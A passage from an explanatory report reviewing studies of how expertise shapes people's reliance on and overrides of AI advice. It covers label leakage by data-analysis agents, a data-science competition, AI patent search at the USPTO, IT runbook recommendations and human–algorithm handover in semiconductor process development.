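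The AI students and the crowdworkers both most liked the robot that gave reasons, but they differed over the other two. The students found the plain announcements easier to understand than the numbers, yet ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent. The crowdworkers preferred the announcements on every measure except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. Across all five measures, the students' odds of giving the robot with the numbers a higher rank were about 2.2 times the crowdworkers' odds.

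The two groups also gave different reasons for respecting the numbers. Some crowdworkers could not follow them and took this as a sign that the robot was intelligent. The students associated mathematics with logic and thought they could use the numbers to repair the robot if it failed. One student said the robot clearly had an algorithm that worked, but admitted having no idea what it would do next.

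The students' view has some merit. A few of them worked out that the numbers stood for actions and that the robot chose the action with the highest number, and a record that an engineer can decode is more useful for repairs than a statement that the robot will turn right. But most of the students valued the numbers before working out what they meant. They had no grounds for thinking one robot more intelligent than another, since all three ran on the same algorithm.

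The experiment is a limited guide to how data specialists behave at work. Its trained participants were students, who differ from crowdworkers in more than their knowledge of AI. Participants also had to rank the robots without ties, so a person who thought them equally intelligent still had to put one first. Nobody had to rely on a robot, so the results only cover stated perceptions. For those perceptions, the experiment provides fairly good evidence that training made people more favourable to numbers they did not understand.

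### An AI agent and a missing column

By 2026 data specialists were also judging whole analyses written by AI agents, systems built on language models that plan a task, write code, run it and revise it with little supervision. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use the same agent on the same task. The group had five each of data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers. Each person had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave and write it up in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text.

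The company had used this task to assess job applicants, who had several days to complete it without AI. The task is tricky because the dataset has no column recording who left. Participants learned this from the instructions and had to deal with it. When the researchers gave an agent the instructions in a single prompt, it filled in the missing information in a way that caused *label leakage*.

A label is the answer that a model learns to predict, in this case whether an employee left. Leakage happens when the inputs give that answer away through a route that would not exist in real use. With a missing label it can happen in four steps:

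1. The agent has no record of departures, so it makes up a rule. For example, it marks an employee as leaving if they work more than 10 hours a week after hours and spend less than 2 hours a month with their manager.
2. It applies the rule to everyone and stores the result in a new column called "left".
3. It trains a model to predict that column, using after-hours work and time with the manager as inputs.
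4. The model rediscovers the rule, and the agent reports excellent accuracy.

The table shows the result for six invented employees. The last column shows what happened to each one, which someone running the analysis would not know.

| Employee | After-hours work (hours a week) | Time with manager (hours a month) | Made-up label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
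| A | 14 | 1 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| B | 12 | 1 | Left | Left | Left |
| C | 15 | 4 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| D | 3 | 1 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |
| E | 5 | 5 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| F | 8 | 3 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |

All six of the model's predictions match the made-up label, but only three match the actual outcomes, which is no better than chance. The notebook would show only the first result, because calculating the second requires data that the company has not supplied.

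Data scientists normally test a model on cases it did not see in training, but that does not help here because the same rule also produced the labels for those cases, so accuracy stays high. Agents sometimes turn the rule into a "risk score" and then remove that score from the inputs, which doesn't help if the model still has the columns used to calculate it. Ma and colleagues gave full marks for avoiding leakage to people who removed or flagged the inputs that defined the label, or who used earlier weeks to predict a later one. These steps remove the circularity, but only real departure records could show whether the model predicts resignations.

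The census data also contained a leak. Kaur and colleagues had changed ages to 38 only for high earners, so a person's recorded age partly revealed whether they were one. In both studies, the sign of a leak was a pattern that looked like a discovery.

### What the 20 professionals noticed

Ma and colleagues divided participants into experts and novices by their own ratings of their data skills, not by job title. The questionnaire covered years of experience, confidence and frequency of practice, with and without AI, in seven areas such as statistics and model building. The eight experts were all five of the data scientists, two product managers and a software engineer. None of the four job groups specialises in why employees resign, so the study compares people with more and less data skill, not data specialists with domain experts.

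The researchers graded each notebook for completeness and validity. A valid notebook handled the missing label sensibly, avoided leakage and tested the model properly. They also asked participants which model they had built, what its label and inputs were, whether the original data contained a label, and whether the model had leakage.

| Result | Experts (8 people) | Novices (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
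| Ran the whole analysis and showed example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Could explain their model's inputs | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Could not say whether the data had a label | 3 of 8 | 5 of 12 |
| Models with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

The denominators vary because some people built too little to grade. Overall, experts finished less of the task, understood more of what they had done, and produced somewhat more valid work.

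The largest difference is in understanding, but the experts' individual scores varied widely, and three of the eight scored zero. One of them, a data scientist with more than ten years' experience, handed the job to several subordinate agents, chose not to look at their intermediate work and ran out of time before reviewing the result. He said he did not verify thousands of lines of code and usually worked this way. Another data scientist scored 100% on understanding but earned only an eighth of the marks for completeness. Because the group had only eight people, one person moving from zero to full marks would raise the average by 12.5 points.

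The evidence that experts did better work is much weaker. A nine-point gap across 17 notebooks could easily be chance, and the experts' leakage rate (67%) would have exceeded the novices' (78%) if one more expert's model had leaked. None of the 11 people whose models had leakage noticed it. Two novices built models without leakage, but probably by luck, since no novice recognised circularity in their own work.

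Job titles separate participants more clearly than the expert label does. Two of the five data scientists spotted leakage or deliberately avoided it, and none of the other 15 participants did. Two participants picked at random would both be data scientists only about 5% of the time. This is the best sign in the study that professional training helps, although the other three data scientists showed no such awareness and the comparison was made after the results were known.

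How people worked may matter as much as what they knew. Two researchers rated how much each participant led the work and how much they left to the agent. People who led more understood more (a correlation of 0.73) but completed less (−0.59). Four of the eight experts examined the data first, broke the task into smaller pieces and challenged the agent's choices, while five of the 12 novices pasted in the instructions and skimmed the result. One of the two data scientists who noticed leakage started with a simple model and added complexity gradually so a person could follow it.

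This way of working was slow. The seven people who understood their work best produced notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the rest. The half-hour limit surely exaggerates that gap, since an applicant with several days could understand the data and still finish. But the time pressure is realistic in one way, because companies buy agents to save time, and an agent can produce code much faster than anyone can check it.

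Two people who asked an AI to check the work still missed the leakage. One, a designer, pasted in the instructions, asked the agent whether its notebook met all the requirements, and submitted an analysis that the designer could not explain. The other, a software engineer, had agents criticise one another. Both notebooks scored 100% for completeness. The language model that proposed marks for the notebooks also sometimes failed to recognise leakage. The researchers corrected 15 of its 160 marks, mostly on the leakage item. The two human graders saw the model's marks before settling on their own, so they may have missed other leaks too, and 11 could be an undercount.

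### Trust, confidence and quality

Before the task, participants rated how much they trusted AI with data work and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those who gave higher ratings were afterwards more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68), more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied with how they had used AI (0.53), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. A manager could therefore have learned very little about the quality of these analyses from how confident the participants sounded, because that confidence was linked to their attitude to AI.

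Participants who rated their data skills higher tended to trust AI more (a correlation of about 0.5), and seven of the eight experts fell into the trusting group. Frequent use of AI raised scores on the skill questionnaire, which may explain part of the correlation. Their greater trust may also be justified, since people who can correct an agent have less to fear from using one.

Novices' stated attitudes were a poor guide to their behaviour, as stated attitudes were in the student-support experiment by Spillner and colleagues. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how involved a person usually needs to be when AI does part of their job. Novices were on average about one point less involved in the actual task than their ratings suggested, whereas experts' ratings roughly matched their behaviour. But the novices were rating their normal jobs, and a designer who keeps close control of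 a design may not know how to control a statistical model. One novice said they would let the AI do what they did not know how to do.

Another exercise suggests that delegation was only part of the problem. Ma and colleagues planted eight defects in a plan and a notebook on a related subject, told participants that an agent had written both documents, and asked them for criticism without AI help. Fourteen of the 20 participants objected that the plan excluded employees who never used the software whose adoption it was meant to study, and 12 objected that it measured adoption in only one way.

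Participants could spot these defects by reading the text, but they did far worse when they had to compare the text with the results. The notebook reported correlations of around −0.005, which means practically no relationship, but its discussion explained only what a strong positive or negative correlation would have meant. Nobody pointed this out, and nobody noticed that the text described a data-cleaning step that the code never performed. Only three people saw that a chart's scale made tiny differences look dramatic.

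These failures closely resemble those of the data scientists who accepted the spike at age 38. In both studies, people judged whether the explanation sounded sensible without checking it against the data. An inspector looking at a heatmap over a photograph can at least see the part it refers to, but a data scientist has to open the code or table to find out what a sentence or chart leaves out.

The study is too small to settle how much expertise helps. It tested 20 volunteers from one company on one task with one agent, and Ma and colleagues present the results as hypotheses for larger studies. No one did the main task without AI, so the study cannot show whether the agent caused the leakage or the participants would have made the same mistake on their own.

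### Competition teams that rejected AI-generated pipelines

Participants in the attrition study had half an hour and no true answers to test against. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that gave people much more time and a way to test their predictions. The researchers ran it for ten days in October 2025, and 29 teams, with 80 members in all, built prediction models for up to 17 problems in six industries. The problems included predicting how long food will keep, which patients will return to hospital and which insurance claims are fraudulent. Teams could use any AI tools and submit up to 100 sets of predictions for each problem, which the organisers scored against hidden answers.

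The organisers generated the data and designed the problems to reward knowledge of the industry. They put some of the information needed for good predictions in images, documents or linked files, and checked that a standard method applied to the main table did poorly. They also supplied written background on each industry, so a data specialist could learn some of that knowledge during the competition.

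#### The measured results

For each problem, the organisers converted a team's rank *r* among *n* entrants into a score of (*n* + 1 − *r*)/*n*, so third place out of 20 would earn 0.90. Teams scored zero for any problem they did not enter. The organisers averaged the scores within each industry and then across the six industries.

The best team scored 0.860 and the median team scored 0.156. After the competition, Luo and colleagues ran several AI systems without human help and worked out where each would have placed. The best agent, MorphMind, would have come ninth with a score of 0.510. Claude Code, a general coding agent, would have come tenth with 0.458. GPT-5.5, which had one attempt at writing the code for each problem, would have come eleventh with 0.415.

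The low median mostly reflects the scoring method. A team that won every problem in one industry and skipped the other five would score 1/6, or 0.167, barely above the median and far below GPT-5.5. The AI systems had an advantage over specialised teams because they attempted every problem, but they had ten minutes for each problem, while the teams had ten days. Because the conditions were so unequal, the rankings cannot show how much better the people were.

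Luo and colleagues conclude that people working with AI did better than either alone. The best teams in their competition clearly beat the AI systems. But every team was free to use AI, and there was no comparison group working without it, so the results can't show whether people did better with AI than they would have alone. The teams' advantage over AI may also be larger than it would be in ordinary work, because the organisers designed the problems to defeat generic methods.

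The AI results varied widely between problems. GPT-5.5 scored 0.933 on predicting the shelf life of food, while Julius AI, a data analysis agent, scored zero. On several other problems, GPT-5.5 also scored close to zero. A team therefore couldn't use a system's average performance to decide how far to rely on it, and had to test its suggestions on each problem.

#### What the teams said

The evidence about overrides is self-reported by the teams. Several said that accepting AI-generated pipelines (the full sequence of steps from raw data to predictions) had made their results worse. Some found that AI systems kept proposing elaborate data transformations that lowered their scores, and they began to think through each problem themselves and use AI only to write the code for solutions they had already chosen. A team that attempted all 17 problems said that inputs based on industry knowledge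 consistently beat automated ones.

For the hospital problems, some teams said they compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges and added measures of how stable those signs were over time. For the banking problems, some said they included rules about credit risk. These examples are the best support for the claim that domain knowledge helped, because a model may have trouble inferring medical knowledge, such as the normal range for blood pressure, from a limited set of patients.

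Other rejections, such as dropping a pipeline because its measured score fell, needed no knowledge of the industry. Some teams also chose a model with a slightly worse score on their own validation data because a gap between the validation and competition scores suggested overfitting, where a model has learned accidental features of the data it was built on. This choice relied on ordinary data-science judgement, as does recognising label leakage.

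The reports can't show how often the teams were right to reject the AI's suggestions. Luo and colleagues did not assign some teams to accept AI pipelines and others to revise them, and they acknowledge that a competition doesn't allow this kind of controlled comparison. Teams are also more likely to remember catching a bad pipeline than discarding a good one without testing it properly.

Still, unlike most people in the other studies, these teams got quick feedback based on answers that the AI had not produced. Such feedback lets a data specialist try an AI's suggestion and undo it if the score falls. In the attrition task, relying on the score in this way would have misled them, because the model with label leakage would have scored highest.

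## Domain knowledge and computing skill in patent searches

Unlike the competition teams, who learned quickly whether an AI's suggestion had improved their results, a patent examiner may never find out. A search that misses an important document looks the same as one where no such document exists, so she has to judge an AI search tool largely from her knowledge of the technology and of how people write patents.

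### What a patent examiner looks for

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention for a limited time. Each application contains *claims*, numbered sentences that define what the applicant wants to control. The examiner, usually trained as an engineer or scientist, compares these claims with the *prior art*, which is roughly everything public before the filing date, including old patents, articles and products. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) search the prior art before they issue an Office action, their formal response to the application (USPTO, 2021).

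If a single earlier document describes everything in a claim, the invention is not new and the examiner should reject the claim. An examiner who misses that document may grant a patent on something that already exists, and a competitor may then have to spend a lot of money challenging it.

A text-matching model can rank millions of earlier patents by their similarity to an application. But patent law gives applicants wide freedom to coin and define the words in their applications. Some new inventions need new names, and an unusual name can also benefit the applicant by keeping the examiner from connecting the invention with an older one.

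Suppose a patent applicant claims "a hand-held graphite marking rod having an elastomeric correction element at one end", which is a pencil with an eraser. The table shows how many of the claim's eight main words appear in each of two fictional earlier patents.

| Earlier patent | Words shared (of 8) | Same invention? |
|---|---|---|
| "Hand-held marking rod having a felt element at one end" | 5 | No, this is a felt-tip pen |
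| "Pencil with a rubber eraser fixed to its end" | 1 | Yes |

A patent search model can learn from human judgments that two patents belong together even when their wording differs. The USPTO says it trained an early search feature, "More Like This", partly on examiners' past citations and on people's ratings of similarity. Such training helps most with established vocabulary, because a term an applicant has just coined has no citation history.

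### An experiment with borrowed expertise

*Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities* (Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal, 2020) tested whether an expert's knowledge could correct this kind of error. Participants searched for the one earlier patent that should defeat an application. The researchers randomly assigned them a machine-learning tool or keyword search, and randomly chose who would receive advice from a senior patent examiner. They balanced the groups by computing background. The experiment measured how well people searched, not whether they said they trusted the tool.

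The random assignment is valuable because experienced professionals differ from beginners in many ways besides knowledge. It should have made the people with and without the advice similar in ability and effort, so the researchers could attribute a difference in their results to the advice.

The machine-learning tool did worse than keyword search at leading people to the decisive patent. It directed them to a narrow set of patents with wording similar to the application's. Keyword search probably did better because people must choose the words themselves. Someone who reads about a graphite marking rod may think to type "pencil", whereas the model starts from the applicant's vocabulary.

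The examiner's advice helped with both tools. Among people using the model, it drew them away from the lookalikes and towards the relevant patent. Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, describe the earlier result more strongly, saying that only participants with access to examiners' knowledge could correctly interpret and use the model's output. But the advice also helped people who searched by keyword, so part of its value did not depend on AI.

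Separately from domain knowledge, people with a computing background did better with the machine-learning tool because they could handle its interface. Choudhury and colleagues call such abilities *vintage-specific skills*, meaning skills tied to a particular generation of technology.

The experiment therefore separates knowing what information the model lacks from being able to act on that knowledge, two abilities that people often combine under "expertise". An examiner may realise that a marking rod is a pencil but be unable to make the software search for pencils, while a programmer may be able to adjust every setting without knowing that the search needs adjusting. Participants got the knowledge from the examiner's advice and the ability to act on it from their own background.

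This computing skill is narrower than a data specialist's expertise, because someone can operate a search tool well without being able to audit its training data or recognise label leakage. The researchers also could not assign computing backgrounds at random, so people who had them may have differed in other ways, such as being more patient with unfamiliar software.

The design leaves out much of an examiner's job. The participants were new to patents and received the crucial knowledge as advice, so they did not have to notice for themselves that the model's results were unsuitable, as a working examiner would. The advice also came from a senior expert, and some participants may have followed it for that reason.

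Choudhury and colleagues deliberately chose a case in which similarity was misleading. Their experiment can therefore show how expertise helps people reject wrong advice (*c*), but not how often it would lead them to reject right advice (*f*). One difficult application also doesn't show that keyword search is generally better, because the most similar patents may well be the relevant ones for most applications.

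### When missing information justifies an override

Choudhury and colleagues attribute the model's error to *input incompleteness*, meaning that the model receives incomplete information when it is used. A data specialist could therefore check the training data thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still have a model that fails on the marking rod because the application never calls it a pencil.

One of the best reasons to override an AI is that it lacks relevant information, as with the compressor near pump 14 and the Zurich patient's paralysed arm. A planner who knows about next month's sales promotion may have the same reason to change a forecast.

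Patent applicants, unlike most patients, may have a reason to mislead the tool that assesses their case. An applicant may choose words that make an earlier invention harder to find, and Choudhury and colleagues attribute some incomplete inputs to such strategic behaviour. A tool's average accuracy could then be misleading, because its errors may be concentrated among the applicants who had most to gain from a failed search.

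However, knowing something that isn't in the text justifies an override only if the information changes the answer and the model hasn't obtained it in another way. For example, an application may never say "pencil", but its classification code may place it among writing instruments, and a model that uses the code may find the right patents. Allen and Choudhury review research suggesting that people with extensive knowledge sometimes wrongly believe they have important information that an algorithm lacks.

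### How experience can lead people to reject good advice

Allen and Choudhury examined this problem among IT support staff at a large Indian technology company. Employees submitted tickets to request help, such as resetting a password or repairing a server. Support staff solved most tickets by following a *runbook*, a set of instructions for a recurring problem. The company had more than 7,000 runbooks, and finding the right one could take half an hour.

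Its machine-learning engineers built a tool that compared a ticket's text with the runbooks and listed the closest matches. The support worker chose a runbook, checked details such as the server address, and let the software carry out the instructions. A worker who didn't want any of the suggestions could "release" the ticket for someone to solve manually later.

The company ran the experiment with 153 support staff. Each had an hour's training and then four hours to work on eight tickets, four with the tool and four without it. Most received slightly different versions of the same four problems with and without the tool, so the researchers could compare each person's results. The tool's first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the participants this.

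Overall, participants resolved 70.3% of tickets with the tool and 68.0% without it, a small difference that could easily be due to chance. Results varied much more by experience. The last column of the table counts only each participant's first attempt at each problem, in case practice affected the second.

| Years of IT experience | Participants | Effect of the tool on tickets resolved (percentage points) | Effect on first attempts only (percentage points) |
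|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 45 | −21.2 | −29.4 |
| Over 3, up to 6 | 44 | +16.2 | −0.6 |
| Over 6, up to 9 | 26 | +19.8 | +21.1 |
| Over 9 | 38 | −5.1 | +4.8 |

Allen and Choudhury conclude that people with moderate experience benefit most, because experience increases both the ability to judge advice and the aversion to accepting it. The evidence is strongest for people with six to nine years of experience. The gain for those with three to six years disappears when only first attempts are counted, and neither result for the most experienced group differs clearly from zero. Less experienced and senior staff also received different tickets, although the tool was about equally accurate on both sets.

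Participants' overrides made them less accurate overall. For every 1,000 tickets, the tool's first suggestion was right on 902 and wrong on 98. Participants rejected 142 of the right suggestions (16%) and 36 of the wrong ones (37%), so they were 2.3 times as likely to reject a wrong suggestion as a right one. Because right suggestions outnumbered wrong ones by 9.2 to 1, that ratio had to exceed 9.2 for overrides to help. Participants ended up with the right runbook for 79.6% of tickets, compared with the 90.2% they would have achieved by always choosing the first suggestion.

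The tool was 90.2% accurate in choosing a runbook, but it would have resolved a smaller share of tickets without help, because it often couldn't fill in details such as the correct server address.

When participants rejected good advice, they mostly released the ticket, which the experiment counted as a failure. In ordinary work, someone would still have solved those tickets, only more slowly, whereas running the wrong runbook could shut down an important server. The participants' caution was worthwhile if avoiding a wrong runbook matters more than about four times as much as using a right one. The experiment also always included the correct runbook in the list, but participants didn't know this, and in real work it may sometimes be missing.

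The least and most experienced workers seem to have released tickets for different reasons. The tickets beginners released took their colleagues an average of nine minutes longer to solve than the tickets beginners attempted. In interviews, beginners said they hadn't known what to do with some tickets. The tickets the most experienced workers released took no longer than those they attempted, which suggests that difficulty was not the reason.

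Experienced workers said they could not know from a short label what a runbook would do. They also felt responsible for damage to connected systems. One imagined a production server going down and said that "an inexperienced employee will never think like that". This is partly a sensible concern about accountability, so calling it just aversion may be unfair. Allen and Choudhury could not tell whether these workers doubted the tool's choice of runbook or its ability to carry out the instructions safely.

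When people attempted a ticket with the tool, those with more experience tended to resolve it more often. This suggests that experience improves judgement, but participants chose which tickets to attempt, so the comparison is not a fair test of skill.

Beginners and experienced workers probably need different help. Allen and Choudhury suggest telling beginners how accurate the tool is, and giving experienced workers more control over it and more information about what it will do. The engineers who built the tool could supply both. A beginner who can't assess a particular suggestion can still compare the tool's 90% accuracy with her own record. A senior worker needs to see which systems the runbook will change.

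### AI search at the US patent office

US patent examiners now have to use AI search. *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (Hanlon, 2025), a memo revising the examiners' manual, made a tool called Similarity Search mandatory from 24 October 2025 for plant applications and for utility applications, which cover how things work or how they are made. Examiners had been using the tool since 2022. The USPTO describes it as an addition to other search tools and lets examiners decide whether to apply the results.

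The tool takes text and classification codes from an application and lists similar American and foreign patent documents. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026), the office's AI search uses non-generative models licensed from Google, which trains them on experts' judgements of whether patents are similar. This training should make the tool less dependent on exact wording, but the patent experiment gives reason to check how well it handles unusual terms.

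Examiners can steer the search by emphasising classification codes or particular words, sentences and paragraphs. Doing so draws on both abilities from the experiment. An examiner needs domain knowledge to recognise that the marking rod is a pencil, and computing skill to know that emphasising the code for writing instruments may find documents about pencils. Emphasising the applicant's own words could make the problem worse. If the application never uses the word "pencil", an ordinary keyword search may be the easier way to add it.

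Drawings are another missing input. OBWB's *AI Use at the USPTO*, a law-firm newsletter, points out that Similarity Search uses an application's text but not its figures, which can be especially important for mechanical inventions. An examiner could recognise a pencil in a drawing immediately, whatever the applicant called it. IPWatchdog's *Design Patent Search Tool is Latest AI Feature for Examiners* (2025) reports that the office introduced an image-search tool, DesignVision, in 2025 for design patents, which protect how a product looks.

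The office has also tried giving AI search results to applicants. Under a pilot launched in October 2025, an applicant could receive up to ten ranked documents before examination began and use them to amend or abandon the application. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Announces Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025) gives the pilot's original limit as 1,600 applications. The office later raised the limit to 3,200, but by 16 April 2026 it had received only 169 requests and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026).

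IPWatchdog takes the low numbers as a sign that patent lawyers doubt the quality of the results. The $450 fee, which the office waived in March 2026, may also have discouraged them. In a reader's comment about one application, a lawyer complained that three of the ten documents in a search were barely relevant and the other seven were far off. One such comment cannot establish how often the tool fails. The office extended the pilot to 1 June to learn more about its effectiveness (Perez, 2026, *USPTO Extends AI-Based Search Pilot Program*). By then it was already planning to give examiners more AI tools for searching and for work before examination (Robertson, 2026, *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up*).

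Most of the published figures measure use rather than accuracy. Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025) quotes an official who said examiners had used an AI search tool almost 850,000 times in a year. According to National Law Review, the USPTO's chief information officer has said that 30% of references come from Similarity Search, but some examiners question the quality of its results. The 30% figure does not show how many of those references examiners would have found anyway, or how many important ones they missed.

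Government auditors have found wider weaknesses in how the office manages and tests new methods. Commerce OIG's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of the office's parent department, called for stronger management of the office's AI tools. The auditors tested two of the six tools then in use to assess governance, and did not set out to measure whether examiners searched better with AI. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the patent office had generally not planned or assessed its patent quality efforts effectively.

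Mandatory use makes it harder to compare examiners with and without the tool, because the office no longer has a normal group of utility examiners working without it. But Hanlon's memo also requires examiners to record their AI queries and the documents those queries retrieve. The office could use these records to count how often the document that defeated a claim appeared only in the AI results, or only in the examiner's other searches. It could also ask a second examiner to search a random sample of applications from scratch, to estimate how often both searches missed a relevant document.

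## Process engineers and algorithms in chip manufacturing

An engineer developing a chip-making process gets a result after every trial, unlike a patent examiner, who may never learn that a search failed. But a trial on a real silicon wafer costs about $1,000 and takes half a day, according to *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024), a talk by an executive at the equipment maker Lam Research. Engineers and any algorithms that advise them therefore have to find a working process from very few results.

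Lam had engineers and algorithms compete at this in a simulation and published the results in *Nature* in 2023. The competition measured outcomes, not stated trust. It began with a disagreement between process engineers and data scientists. Keren Kanarik, a former process engineer whose team ran the competition, says in Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development* (2023) that data scientists had told her AI could cut the cost of the work, and she didn't know whether to believe them.

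### The etching competition

Plasma etching uses an electrically charged gas to cut tiny features into a wafer. Players had to cut a hole about 200 nanometres wide and 2,500 deep into silicon dioxide. They chose a *recipe* of 11 settings, such as pressure, plasma power, gas flows and temperature, and the simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole.

All six measurements had to fall within the ranges listed in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025). For example, the hole had to be 190 to 210 nanometres wide both at the top and at its widest point, and at least 350 nanometres of the protective mask had to remain. Fixing one measurement can easily push another out of range.

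Players paid for each recipe and for each batch of recipes they submitted, and the winner was whoever reached the target at the lowest total cost. Three senior engineers, three junior engineers and some people with no process experience took part. Three algorithms represented the data scientists, so the competition can't show how well a data scientist would have chosen recipes without one.

A senior engineer won the human contest, spending $105,000. Gu and colleagues put a senior engineer's effort at 84 trials. At $1,000 each, those trials would account for $84,000 of the winner's spending, leaving $21,000 for batch costs.

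| Who chose the recipes | Cost of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| Best senior engineer | $105,000 |
| Algorithm alone, in one run allowed to finish | $739,000 |
| Best engineer first, then the best algorithm | $52,000 (median) |

The researchers stopped many of the algorithms' solo runs early to save time. The one they let finish reached the target at seven times the engineer's cost. Kanarik concluded that the data scientists "were right and they were wrong", because AI could help, but only after an expert had guided it.

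### How Bayesian optimisation chooses a trial

All three algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses the model to predict the result of any untried recipe and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The most successful of Lam's algorithms used a Gaussian process, a model that predicts similar results for similar recipes and whose uncertainty grows further from the recipes already tried.

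The algorithm then has to choose between testing a recipe that looks good and testing one it knows little about. One common rule, which Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, set out, gives each candidate a score:

score = predicted quality + *k* × uncertainty

A larger *k* makes the algorithm explore more. Suppose only pressure can vary, quality runs from 0 to 100, and *k* is 2.

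| Pressure (millitorr) | Predicted quality | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 70 | 3 | 76 |
| 24 | 66 | 10 | 86 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

The algorithm tries 24 first, although it predicts a better result at 18, because 24 might turn out to be much better than predicted. Suppose the trial gives a quality of 62. The uncertainty at 24 then almost disappears, and the score for 24 falls to about 62. If the other rows stay roughly the same, the algorithm next tries 60, which has the worst predicted result of the three recipes, so an engineer watching might think the algorithm had broken down.

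Exploring this way is affordable with one setting but not with 11, because testing every combination of just a high and a low value for each setting would take 2,048 recipes and cost about $2 million. Kanarik says the algorithms "just got lost" at the start, when they lacked the experience to rule out regions.

### When to hand over control

The engineers, by contrast, made rapid progress at first, then slowed down as they tried to bring all six measurements into range together. Gottscho calls this point the "inflection of frustration". Kanarik says experience made no difference near the target. Senior engineers, junior engineers and complete beginners all changed one or two settings at a time, almost at random, whereas the algorithms could adjust every setting at once.

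Her team therefore tried a strategy it called "human first, computer last". The engineer worked up to a chosen transfer point, then gave the algorithm the results so far and a narrower range for each setting. After that, the algorithm chose every recipe and the engineer could not intervene.

The narrower ranges that Gu and colleagues attribute to senior engineers limit pressure to between 12 and 30 millitorr, from a possible 5 to 120, and fix the pulse frequency at a single value. Multiplying the fractions of the full ranges that remain for the other ten settings gives about one part in 30,000 of the original space.

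The cost depended heavily on when the engineer handed over to the algorithm. At the earliest point tested, only 42% of runs with the best engineer's data reached the target for less than that engineer had spent alone. At a later point, 99% did. As the engineer supplied more data, the typical cost first fell, because the algorithm had more to learn from, and then rose, because the engineer was paying for trials that the algorithm would have chosen better.

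At the bottom of the V, the engineer and algorithm together spent about half what the engineer had spent alone. They also did far better than the algorithm alone, so this is complementarity in the full sense. But the researchers found the bottom of the V only by looking back over completed runs, and its position depended on both the engineer and the algorithm. Kanarik says a fairly wide range of transfer points still saved money. An engineer could hand over when progress stalls, which fits the account of the two stages, but this rule would need testing on a process whose best transfer point nobody knew beforehand.

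The starting engineer's skill still mattered when the algorithm was used. Pairing the algorithm with more senior engineers generally gave lower costs, although one junior engineer did as well with it as the seniors.

### Trials that look wrong to the engineer

Once engineers hand control to the algorithm, they can no longer override it. Kanarik says the algorithm's first move after the transfer was often unusual, changing all the settings at once. Engineers usually change one or two so that they can tell what caused the result. She compares the doubt this creates to seeing rain outside when a previously reliable weather app says it is dry. The engineer needs faith, without any guarantee, that the algorithm will eventually reach the target.

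The override formula from the start of this report does not fit such trials well, because it assumes that each recommendation is either right or wrong. A trial at 60 millitorr that produces a terrible hole may still save money by showing that the algorithm can ignore high pressures. An engineer who vetoes it because it will probably fail is judging it by the wrong standard. Her veto would be justified if she knew the recipe could damage the equipment, or if she already knew the result and could give it to the algorithm without running the trial.

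Kanarik reports that Lam's engineers were open to the arrangement and "more than happy" to let the computer finish the tedious part. This is a manager's description of colleagues rather than a measurement of their trust. Engineers in the competition could not interfere after the transfer, so applying the 99% figure to real work assumes that they would leave the algorithm alone there too.

*Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) proposes a method in which the expert contributes throughout the search, instead of control being transferred once. It criticizes earlier methods for using the expert's knowledge only at the beginning and giving her no guaranteed say in which trials were run. Continuous involvement would let an engineer correct a search that was going wrong, but it would also give her more opportunities to block useful exploration.

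### From the simulator to the factory

The simulator made the comparison possible. Gottscho estimates that a simulated trial costs 11 cents and takes eight minutes, so the researchers could run hundreds or thousands of games on exactly the same process. In a laboratory, measurement errors and differences between wafers would have made the results harder to compare.

Dealing with those differences is also part of an engineer's job. Kanarik points out that a recipe run today will probably not give exactly the result it gave three years ago, because hidden variables have changed. An algorithm near the target might wrongly attribute such a change to its own adjustments. An engineer might make the same mistake, or might remember that someone had serviced the machine that morning. A competition without such disturbances doesn't test that kind of knowledge.

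Gottscho argues that people can learn useful lessons from a simulator even if its predictions aren't precise. The argument is convincing for the general pattern, since real engineers also face many settings, costly trials and tight tolerances. It is less convincing for the 50% cost saving, which depends on the prices, the target and this particular etch. Lam also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the simulation software its researchers used.

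A more serious limitation is that only six engineers competed, and the main results come from the work of one. Repeating the algorithm's part many times shows how much luck affects its results, but not how much engineers differ. The advantage of senior over junior engineers is plausible but poorly measured, because each group had only three people.

Lam has since used the approach on real wafers. Kanarik says the results have been good, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* also reports that she thinks this work supports the method. Neither account gives costs or success rates.

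### The opposite order on real wafers

In the most informative later test, which reversed the order, Leeftink and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to develop a process for laser dicing, which cuts a finished wafer into separate chips. They aimed to cut as fast as possible without weakening or cracking the chips. The task again had 11 settings, this time spread over three passes of the laser. An expert normally needs two to four weeks to adapt the process to a new kind of wafer.

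| Recipe for production wafers | Wafers per hour | Met the quality requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe from a database | 3.70 | No |
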